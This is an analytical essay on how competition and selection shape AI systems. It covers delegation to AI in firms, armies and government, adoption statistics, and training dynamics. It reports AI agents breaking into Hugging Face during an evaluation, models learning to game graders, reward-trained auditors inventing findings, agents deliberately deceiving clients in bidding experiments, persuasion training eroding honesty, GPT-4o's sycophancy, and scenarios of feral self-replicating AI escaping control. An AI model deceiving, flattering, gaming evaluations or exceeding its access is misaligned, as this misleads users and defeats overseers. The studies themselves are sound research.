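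Many of those who select AI don't look far ahead either. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders aim at a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people favour some animals over others without such an aim. Customers who renew a chatbot contract are mostly unconscious selectors, because they want a chatbot that works this year and have no plan for what chatbots should be like in ten years.

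Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that markets can produce results that no participant intended, but reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Critics once predicted that competition would erode safety standards in nuclear power, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy.

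Boudry and Friederich add that these examples depend on consumers, regulators or courts making safety profitable. Airline passengers care about safety because they are on the plane. A company that buys AI to screen job applicants has less reason to care, since most of the AI's mistakes hurt the applicants. Nuclear power shows that regulation can protect people who aren't customers, but reactor regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant. Boudry and Friederich admit that general-purpose AI could go wrong in so many ways that regulators may not identify them all in advance. They see no reason why this would produce selfish AI, and they are probably right, but it could still produce plenty of AI that is harmful in other ways.

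The evidence from AI companies is mixed. Boudry cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that the companies are racing towards better *alignment*, the match between a system's behaviour and what people intend. Newer models score better on alignment tests, and the pressure to release them has given companies a reason to develop better alignment tools. But Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. At the same time, OpenAI described how it was using AI to speed up its own research. Pachocki's appeal makes most sense if one company cannot set a safe pace alone.

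Competition also limits what outsiders can see. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This may well have been prudent, but it leaves customers and regulators, who are supposed to be among the breeders, with less information. Boudry and Friederich's picture of freely shared improvements also looks less accurate for the leading companies, which have strong reasons to keep their best methods secret.

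### How much people still direct

The domestication argument dates from when people did almost all the work of developing AI. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of it, though it is hard to say exactly how much.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own. Without human intervention, the agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures and adds that the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*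 (2026) notes that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the uncertainty is large and METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, the acceleration is half of the current pace, so AI's share of it is 40% of the current pace. This excludes any help AI already gave in the earlier period.

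*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article describes AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug the next models, so people still take part in the work. But "major factor" is an executive's impression, and we can't tell from it how much those scientists still decide.

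All this evidence is about labour, but domestication depends on who controls reproduction. A developer could automate nearly all of its coding and still have people decide which models to train and release. Monitoring training runs is closer to selection, because whoever watches a run can influence whether it continues. OpenAI's agents are already fairly good at this monitoring.

Boudry and Friederich argue that even if AI systems took over the choice of successors, selection wouldn't be blind, since advanced AI would use foresight. This seems right, but their argument is much less reassuring in that case. They expect docile AI because human breeders want it. If AI systems do the breeding, the outcome depends on what those systems favour, and foresight alone doesn't make that good for people.

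People may also be late to notice that they are handing over this role. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### If AI goes feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that escaped human control and reproduced by themselves could come to seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. This could happen if the systems varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an extreme version, a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners build more robots like themselves.

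Domestic animals and plants often do badly in the wild, but some survive there. The biological review *Getting Back to Nature* describes domestication as reversible. Müller and colleagues argue that feral AI might be particularly hard to eradicate, because any imperfect attempt would spare the variants best at evading it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this point and thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release self-replicating AI, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with tame AI systems hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but admits that human hunters wiped out several species of large animals.

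Müller and colleagues cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without human help. They see this as a sign that a move to the ecosystem scenario is becoming possible, though they agree that evolution did not produce this ability.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and OpenAI announced steps to strengthen the security, monitoring and alignment of its models.

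The break-in is good evidence that a company can own AI systems, and decide when to run them, without controlling everything they do. It would be evidence of natural selection among AI systems only if the traits that led these agents to break in also caused them to leave more successors than others. OpenAI's measures are meant to prevent such behaviour, so if they work, agents with those traits should leave fewer successors. The break-in alone also does not show that the agents had a drive to survive, because an agent with only a narrow target of the kind Boudry describes could also break into a computer to reach it.

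Breeders of AI rely on evaluations to decide which systems to keep. If agents learn what graders reward, a high score becomes weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere, and a developer that builds on the highest scorers may select for skill at being graded. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds for when a system has become able to evolve. Any threshold based on test scores would have the same weakness.

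## Why firms, armies and governments hand work to AI

Competition can only select among AI systems that people already use. Organisations usually hand a job to AI in stages, and those who gain from a stage are often not those who would suffer from a mistake. The following example, of an insurer that settles claims, uses invented figures.

### The steps of delegation

At first, AI drafts letters and summarises files, while a clerk reads everything and makes the decision. The clerk saves time, and most of the AI's mistakes do no harm beyond taking a minute to correct.

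When an insurer uses AI to process claims, the AI proposes a decision and a clerk approves or rejects it. The insurer gains most, because each clerk can get through several times as many claims. Clerks are worse off, because they still sign each decision and take the blame for any error, but now have two minutes to find it instead of twenty.

As the AI improves, its errors become rarer, which is good for policyholders but makes each error more expensive to find. If a check costs $2 and the AI gets one claim in 20 wrong, the insurer spends $40 on checks for each error it finds. If the AI gets one in 10,000 wrong, that rises to $20,000. It also becomes harder to motivate clerks to check carefully. With one error in 10,000 claims, a clerk who checks 200 a day would come across an error about once every ten weeks, and a manager can't easily tell a careful clerk from one who approves everything.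 *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that motivating people to oversee AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

An insurer that uses AI to decide claims can save money by having fewer clerks check the decisions. Suppose a wrongly refused claim costs the insurer $500 in complaints and the policyholder $30,000. Spending $20,000 on checks to prevent that error would lose the insurer money, even though it would save the insurer and policyholder money overall. If the insurer cuts the checks, it keeps the wages and the policyholder takes on the risk, probably without knowing it. A court could make the checks worthwhile for the insurer by making it pay the full $30,000. Meanwhile, the remaining clerks lose the practice they would need to take the work back.

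Next, the instructions become more open-ended. Managers might ask the AI to bring down the cost of claims this year, rather than to settle a particular claim under the terms of the policy. They no longer have to work out how to cut costs, but they have also approved methods they never considered, such as asking for one more document from the claimants most likely to give up.

Finally, the insurer gives the AI access to bank accounts and to other companies' systems. Until now, an error affected only one claim, but a single error can now empty an account, and some of the loss may fall on garages and banks that had no say in the decision. A daily spending limit would cap the loss but cause some delay.

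### Replacement and imitation

Hendrycks expects delegation to AI to spread through a market both by replacement, as firms that use AI outgrow those that don't, and by imitation, as other firms start using it too.

AI use can spread much faster when firms copy each other than when AI-using firms outgrow the rest. Suppose AI-using firms have 5% of a market and grow by 8% a year, while the others grow by 3%. The ratio of AI users' sales to everyone else's then rises by about 4.9% a year, so it takes about 62 years to go from 1:19 to 1:1, when AI users have half the market. Now suppose that all firms grow equally fast, but a fifth of the remaining firms copy the AI users each year. The share without AI falls from 95% to 76%, 61% and then 49%, so AI users have half the market in about three years.

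A fifth is a high rate for the start, when there are few AI users to copy. Suppose instead that only 1% of non-users copy them in a year when AI users make up 5% of the market, and that this rate rises steadily to 10% a year when they make up half. AI users would then reach half the market in about 16 years, still about four times as fast as by replacement.

Actual adoption has been much too fast for replacement to explain. The share of British businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026, according to official figures reported by the law firm CMS (2026). At the growth rates in the example, replacement alone would take about 29 years to produce that increase.

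AI spreads by replacement only if it helps firms grow, but it can spread by imitation if managers merely believe that it does, or worry about looking backward. *Caught up in the AI rat race* finds that pressure from technologically advanced peers leads companies to exaggerate their AI investment. The companies that exaggerated attracted more capital but ran less efficiently. Some of what spreads from firm to firm is therefore talk about AI, and a practice can become common before anyone knows whether it is profitable.

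### How far delegation has gone

The share of firms that use AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In September 2023, the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. According to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% did by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the figure. Under the new wording, 17.3% said yes in November 2025 and 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The latest figure is slightly higher than the 20% to 23% of businesses that had expected to be using AI within six months, as reported in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

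These figures give every firm equal weight, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when firms were weighted by their number of employees. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that by October 2026 the share was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% among those with one to four. Willison also noticed that the Bureau had started to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, because of an executive order. The effect of this change on the next results is hard to predict.

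Other measures are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but this figure comes from payments handled by Ramp, whose customers aren't a cross-section of American business. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI and that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, so employees may well be using AI more than their companies tell the Census Bureau.

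In the European Union, the share of businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. The share varies widely by country, with 42.0% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania, according to the Cyprus Mail (2025). Newer national figures show fast growth in countries with both high and low use. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) records a rise of 17 percentage points in one year, to 55%. In Latvia, the share rose by 6.3 points in a year to 18.5%, according to the Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

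Most firms that use AI appear to be at the first two steps, where a person still decides. In Britain, adoption nearly tripled, but the average number of AI technologies per adopting business rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, and just 10% of adopters used AI extensively. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) covers a survey of small and medium-sized European companies, 42% of which used AI or other software to help manage work. Most of these users called their use limited and experimental, and the companies described only 2% of decisions as fully automated. Large companies seem to be moving faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among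 smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

### Whether rivals cause it

Firms in an industry could all adopt AI at the same time because it has become cheap, without influencing one another. To test whether they do influence one another, an experiment can change what some firms know about their rivals.

Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders*, ran an experiment in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. They asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. They then told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true figures, which were usually higher than the firms had guessed. The informed firms planned to devote 10.1% of their investment to AI over the next year, compared with 8.3% for the rest. Firms raised the AI share of their planned investment by about 0.57 percentage points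 for each one-point increase in the share of domestic rivals they expected to invest in AI. News about foreign firms had no significant effect.

This is good evidence that firms respond to one another, though it measures plans, not purchases. It doesn't fully establish why they respond. Managers may fear falling behind, or they may reason that if similar firms are buying AI, it is probably worth buying. The difference matters because a firm learning from others should stop once it learns that AI isn't worth the money, while one afraid of falling behind might keep buying. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in less concentrated markets, where a firm has more to fear from rivals, so fear probably explains at least part of the response.

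In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave similar information to half of about 3,000 Italian firms. The information raised the share that planned to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans for AI. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect on AI plans, and the researchers suggest that firms were more cautious about AI because much of their use of it was still experimental. Firms in concentrated markets seemed to respond somewhat more, the reverse of the later finding, but that difference could easily be chance.

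### The over-automation trap

Firms might hand over too much work even if none of them copied the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show how this could happen in a model of several identical firms whose customers include their own workers. AI can do any task more cheaply than a person, but each additional task is harder to automate than the last. Workers who lose their jobs recover only part of their income, so they spend less. The firms share the remaining sales equally, and in the basic version the owners spend none of their profits in the sector.

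Suppose a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves a firm $70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the sector's products, so the sector loses $35 in sales. If the sector has seven firms, each loses $5. A firm deciding whether to automate therefore compares its $70 saving with its own $5 loss and ignores the $30 its rivals lose.

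To complete the example, let the cost of fitting AI into the firm rise by $1 per task with every percentage point of tasks already automated. Each firm then stops at 65%. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35%. In general:

**each firm's choice = (s − ℓ/N) / k**

**the firms' joint choice = (s − ℓ) / k**

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ is the sector's lost sales per task, N is the number of firms and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. With the same figures, the number of competitors makes a large difference:

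| Number of firms | Lost sales each firm counts | Tasks automated | Average profit gained per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | 35% | $6.13 |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% | $4.59 |
| 7 | $5 | 65% | $1.63 |
| Very many | almost $0 | 70% | almost $0 |

The last column shows how a firm's profit differs from what it would be if nobody automated, averaged over all its tasks, automated or not. A monopolist automates 35% of tasks and keeps the gain. When many firms compete, they automate twice as much, but their profits barely rise and many more workers lose their jobs.

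Firms can't escape the trap by foreseeing it, because in this model each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. Even if they all promised to hold back, each would do better by breaking the promise. The trap is therefore separate from imitation, and the two could easily work together.

The result depends on how much workers earn after they lose their jobs. If they soon earn as much elsewhere, the gap between the two choices disappears, and if they earn more, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call their simplifications conservative, partly because layoffs in one sector also reduce spending in others, but not all of them are. If owners spent half of their profits in the sector, the seven firms would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%. The model also has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls. They say that displacement on the necessary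 scale has not happened so far, and they describe a vulnerability rather than a present crisis.

### What has happened to jobs

In February 2026, the payments company Block dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. A chief executive may prefer that explanation to admitting to having hired too many people, so broader data are more useful than company announcements.

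Surveys of firms show very little change in employment from AI. When the US Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok). Nine in ten of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on employment over three years, though on average they expected AI to cut it by 0.7% over the next three. In Britain, 4% of businesses that use AI say it has reduced their headcount (The Next Web, 2026).

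Young people seem to have been affected first. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that in the American jobs most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) describes a similar pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Surveys that ask firms only about dismissals would miss vacancies left unfilled. However, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so some of the decline elsewhere may have other causes.

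Call centres are the clearest case of a whole occupation in decline. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that global call centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who leave call centres find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The trap requires displaced workers to recover only part of their income, as happens here, but a fall of about 5% in one occupation over nearly three years is far too small to leave an economy short of customers.

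### Where people stay or return

Handing some work to AI would still be a mistake because AI does it badly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models often relied on first attempts and failed to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for companies hoping to replace human checkers with AI.

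A few companies that handed work to AI have since returned some of it to people. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting human agents again. That August, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 jobs, which it had made after introducing an AI system to answer calls, and admitted it had misjudged whether it needed the roles. The bank's staff union said calls had been increasing.

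These reversals show that imitation can lead firms to give AI work it cannot yet do. They are less useful for predicting how long people will keep the work, because they concern the systems of 2025, and because Klarna kept its chatbot and added people around it. Better AI would remove poor quality as a reason for reversal, but not a legal duty to provide a human, like the Californian rule on customer service, or some customers' preference for talking to a person whatever the quality. Distrust may fade more slowly than the errors that caused it. In the European survey, 49% of companies said they did not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff, and about as many cited cost, legal uncertainty or lack of expertise as obstacles.

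### Armies

Falling behind is more dangerous for a state than for a company, because a company can try to win back lost customers, while a state that loses a war may not get another chance. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons if they automate, and a 99% chance of losing the war if they don't. Leaders who regard defeat as the end of their nation may accept the 10% risk, even though the catastrophe would also harm countries that took no part in the decision.

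This conclusion depends on an extreme pair of numbers. If automation reduced the chance of defeat only from 50% to 45%, the same 10% risk of extinction would not be worth taking, even for a leader who thought extinction no worse than defeat. The pressure to automate grows as each side becomes more convinced that AI will decide the war, whether or not that belief is correct.

Speed adds to this pressure, because an army that waits for an officer to approve each response can lose a battle to systems that react in seconds. In "Automated Warfare", a story by Hendrycks and colleagues, military leaders hand over control of retaliation for this reason. They would prefer that all countries automated less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. One system then mistakes a malfunction for an attack and strikes back, the other side's systems retaliate, and the war ends before people have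 worked out how it began. The stock market had a milder accident of this kind in 2010, when trading algorithms amplified an ordinary fluctuation and a trillion dollars of value vanished within minutes. The market soon recovered, but cities destroyed in a war would not recover so quickly.

The insurer could learn how often its AI was wrong from thousands of decisions a day. Major wars are rare, and an exercise can't reproduce everything an enemy might do to confuse a system, so an army may have to cut human checks without ever establishing that errors are rare. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An automated system in his place would have needed to handle correctly a fault that its designers had not foreseen.

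Using autonomous weapons spares the attacker's own soldiers. This is a real benefit, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it also removes one of the main reasons leaders hesitate to go to war. Commanders may also find it easier to blame an autonomous system for killing civilians.

Armies have their own reasons to keep people in charge, since a weapon that ignores orders is useless to them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, because each has enough submarines and missiles to retaliate without reacting in seconds. Agreeing on the same rule for drones or cyber defence would be much harder, because a minute's delay there may decide the outcome.

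### Public administration

Public agencies hand work to AI mainly because they have more cases than staff, not because they face competition. A slow tax office does not lose taxpayers to a rival. The public can add to an agency's workload without meaning to. If applicants use AI to write more and longer appeals, an agency with the same number of officials will probably need AI to read them.

When a government agency automates decisions about benefits, it saves money and its officials get through the backlog, while the risk falls on claimants. They can't switch to another provider, as customers who dislike an insurer's chatbot can. If the system stops their benefits, they can only complain, go to court or wait for an election.

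Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how badly automating government work can go wrong, even with simple software. The system took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year, and compared it with the earnings they had reported each fortnight, so people with irregular work appeared to have received too much in benefits. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, but under the new scheme recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from over 400,000 people. It cut the checking because it expected to save money, even though errors had not become rare and it faced no pressure from a competitor.

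The law can slow the handover of work to AI more directly in government than in business, because courts can strike down an official decision that nobody properly considered. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. But national laws can authorise exceptions if they include safeguards, so a government that wants to save money can loosen this rule to some extent.

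## Which traits competition rewards in AI systems and their developers

An organisation that has handed work to an AI system eventually has to decide whether to renew it, replace it or buy more of it. Hendrycks lists traits that could lead the organisation to keep or expand a system, whatever its developers intended: being useful, seeming useful, resisting removal, gaining resources, and having weak *side-constraints* (limits on what the system may do to reach its goal).

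### How each trait could spread

Useful systems spread because people keep and recommend them. This is probably the strongest selection pressure on AI, and it usually benefits people.

Buyers reward AI systems that seem useful, whether or not they are, because buyers can only act on their impressions. Similarly, the people who rate a model's answers during training reward what they believe to be true. Suppose they are wrong about one question in 20. A model that always gives the correct answer gets 95% of the marks, while a model that says what the raters expect gets all of them, even if it has no intention of deceiving anyone.

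A system is hard to remove if its owners are reluctant to switch it off, whatever their reason. Hendrycks gives the example of AI companions, whose users may come to rely on them emotionally and oppose deactivating them even if they prove dangerous in other ways. Warm companions can come to dominate without doing anything to avoid being shut down. Suppose that equal numbers of people sign up for a cold companion and a warm one each month, and keep the cold one for a month and the warm one for a year. After a year, about 92% of the companions in use will be warm.

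A system with more resources usually does its job better. An AI sales assistant with access to customer records and an advertising budget will sell more than one without. If some assistants ask for these resources more often than others, and managers sometimes agree, those that ask more often will on average perform better, and companies will copy them. A habit of asking, picked up from training text, would be enough to start this process.

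The value of weak side-constraints depends on the law and how well regulators enforce it. Hendrycks imagines an AI system that is allowed to risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns $1 million and the fine is $5 million. If regulators catch one case in ten, fines average $500,000 per shortcut, so the company whose AI takes the shortcut comes out ahead. If they catch three in ten, fines average $1.5 million per shortcut, and the company with the law-abiding AI does better.

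Competition can also eliminate a good trait that developers have nothing against, because the methods that win happen to lack it. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger, but people couldn't inspect its reasoning in the same way. Hendrycks counts this loss of transparency as an erosion of safety by competition.

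Whether competition removes a harmful trait depends largely on whom the trait hurts, as with the AI that screens job applicants. Competition should quickly remove systems that waste the buyer's money, but it may reward ones that mislead the buyer's customers or flatter the manager who signs the contract.

### Selection during training

Much of the selection takes place before anyone buys anything. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts each task many times, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely in future. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours this will make more common:

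**push towards a behaviour per batch = κη · π · Ā**

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The push increases the logarithm of the behaviour's weight, so it multiplies the odds that the behaviour appears.

The share π matters because training can only reward what the model already does. Suppose κη · Ā stays at 0.1. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts takes about 500 batches to reach 2%, while one that appears in 20% takes only about 35 batches to reach 40%. A trait inherited from a model's predecessor therefore has a long head start over one the model would have to discover by chance. The report compares predicted with actual gains across 318 training runs. A behaviour's share before reinforcement learning was already useful for predicting its gain, and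 adding its advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate.

This evidence is more precise than is usual in the dispute over AI evolution. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) points out that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion, and proposes another way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common.

A developer who chooses the reward badly can quickly get a model that only seems useful. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI auditors, models that question other models to find hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. Rewarding an auditor for identifying a behaviour they had planted also failed, because it learned to announce conclusions it had not established.

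Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and used models with nothing planted in them for half of the training cases. The auditor was under as much pressure to score well as before, but inventing a problem no longer raised its score. Its false alarm rate stayed below 1%, and a small model trained this way matched a much larger one.

### Competing for customers, voters and contracts

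El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. They gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, three jobs: selling products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Another AI model played 20 people with different biographies, who chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. One version of the training also used the audience's reasons for its choices. They instructed the models throughout to stay truthful.

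Training made the models more successful and usually less honest. A trained model's advertisement for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone", a material that neither the product description nor the original model's advertisement mentioned. A model trained on news posts raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The table below shows the share of messages with each problem before and after the training that included the audience's reasons. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of biographies. The last column shows the average relative change in that repeat, across both models and both kinds of training.

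| Problem | Qwen | Llama | Second audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +18% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +19% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 0% |
| Disinformation in news posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +9% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | −6% |

Populism and misleading advertisements increased with both audiences. Election disinformation increased only with the first, so that increase seems to depend on the audience. Llama's news posts became more accurate while gaining readers' approval, which shows that success and honesty don't always conflict.

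Some of the increases are also too small to be strong evidence. The headline sales result is a 14% rise in Llama's misrepresentation. El and Zou had a model check the messages three times, and the trained and untrained versions of Llama each scored 2.54% in two of their three checks. Llama's rise from 2.4% to 3.6% with the second audience is more convincing because all three checks of the trained model gave higher figures than any check of the untrained one.

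El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and they chose the trained Llama's version in 56% of 925 choices. So success with an artificial audience carried over to people. But these people only said which product they would rather buy. The training didn't imitate what can happen after a sale, when a customer who has received the wrong watch case can return it and leave a bad review.

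In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let AI agents change their own strategies. Two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 scenarios, and each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and schedule. A third model played the client and chose a winner based on what the bidders said, while a fourth, which could see the profiles, counted false claims. After a session, an agent read the record, worked out why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions.

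With no mention of deception in the instructions, the average win rate of the six models tested rose from 6% to 37% after the revision. The average share of turns containing deception rose from 48% to 63%, with an increase for every model. According to Ying and colleagues, the agents deceived deliberately. In its private reflections, Gemini opted for deception in 80% of turns.

Ying and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusions that deception emerges spontaneously and that it is *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that once most agents deceive, an honest newcomer can't do better. In 84% to 94% of sessions, agents told at least one falsehood even before they revised their instructions, so competition intensified an existing tendency. The agents also made only one revision, and the researchers never introduced honest newcomers into a population of deceivers.

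The comparison between deceptive and honest strategies is also less clear than it looks. When the researchers steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini won every contest while deceiving in only about 40% of its turns. It made more separate false claims in those turns than agents revised without steering, so it was hardly honest, but it did not need to deceive constantly. However, strategies steered towards deception transferred better to new scenarios. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all of its contests after a revision aimed at deception and 67% after one aimed at honesty.

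The client in this experiment could not check references, and the winner did not have to deliver the work. Real contracts rarely meet both conditions, though one-off sales to strangers come close. The result is best read as evidence about markets where buyers can't verify claims and sellers don't expect to deal with them again.

### Flattery and persuasion

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

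OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how one of the company's models became more sycophantic. OpenAI had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check.

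The flattering model then passed a second round of selection. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, and its results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, though none of those tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

OpenAI's flattering update is the clearest real case of the usual measures of competition rewarding a harmful trait, because the people who approved of the flattery were the people it could harm. OpenAI also succeeded in reversing it. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the 27th and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. It then promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. Users and journalists noticed the change at once because it was crude. A model that became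 slightly more agreeable with each update would have been much harder to catch.

Persuasiveness is another trait that customers might pay for. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Charities, political campaigns and fraudsters therefore all have a strong reason to use AI instead of human persuaders.

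Covert influence seems to be much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

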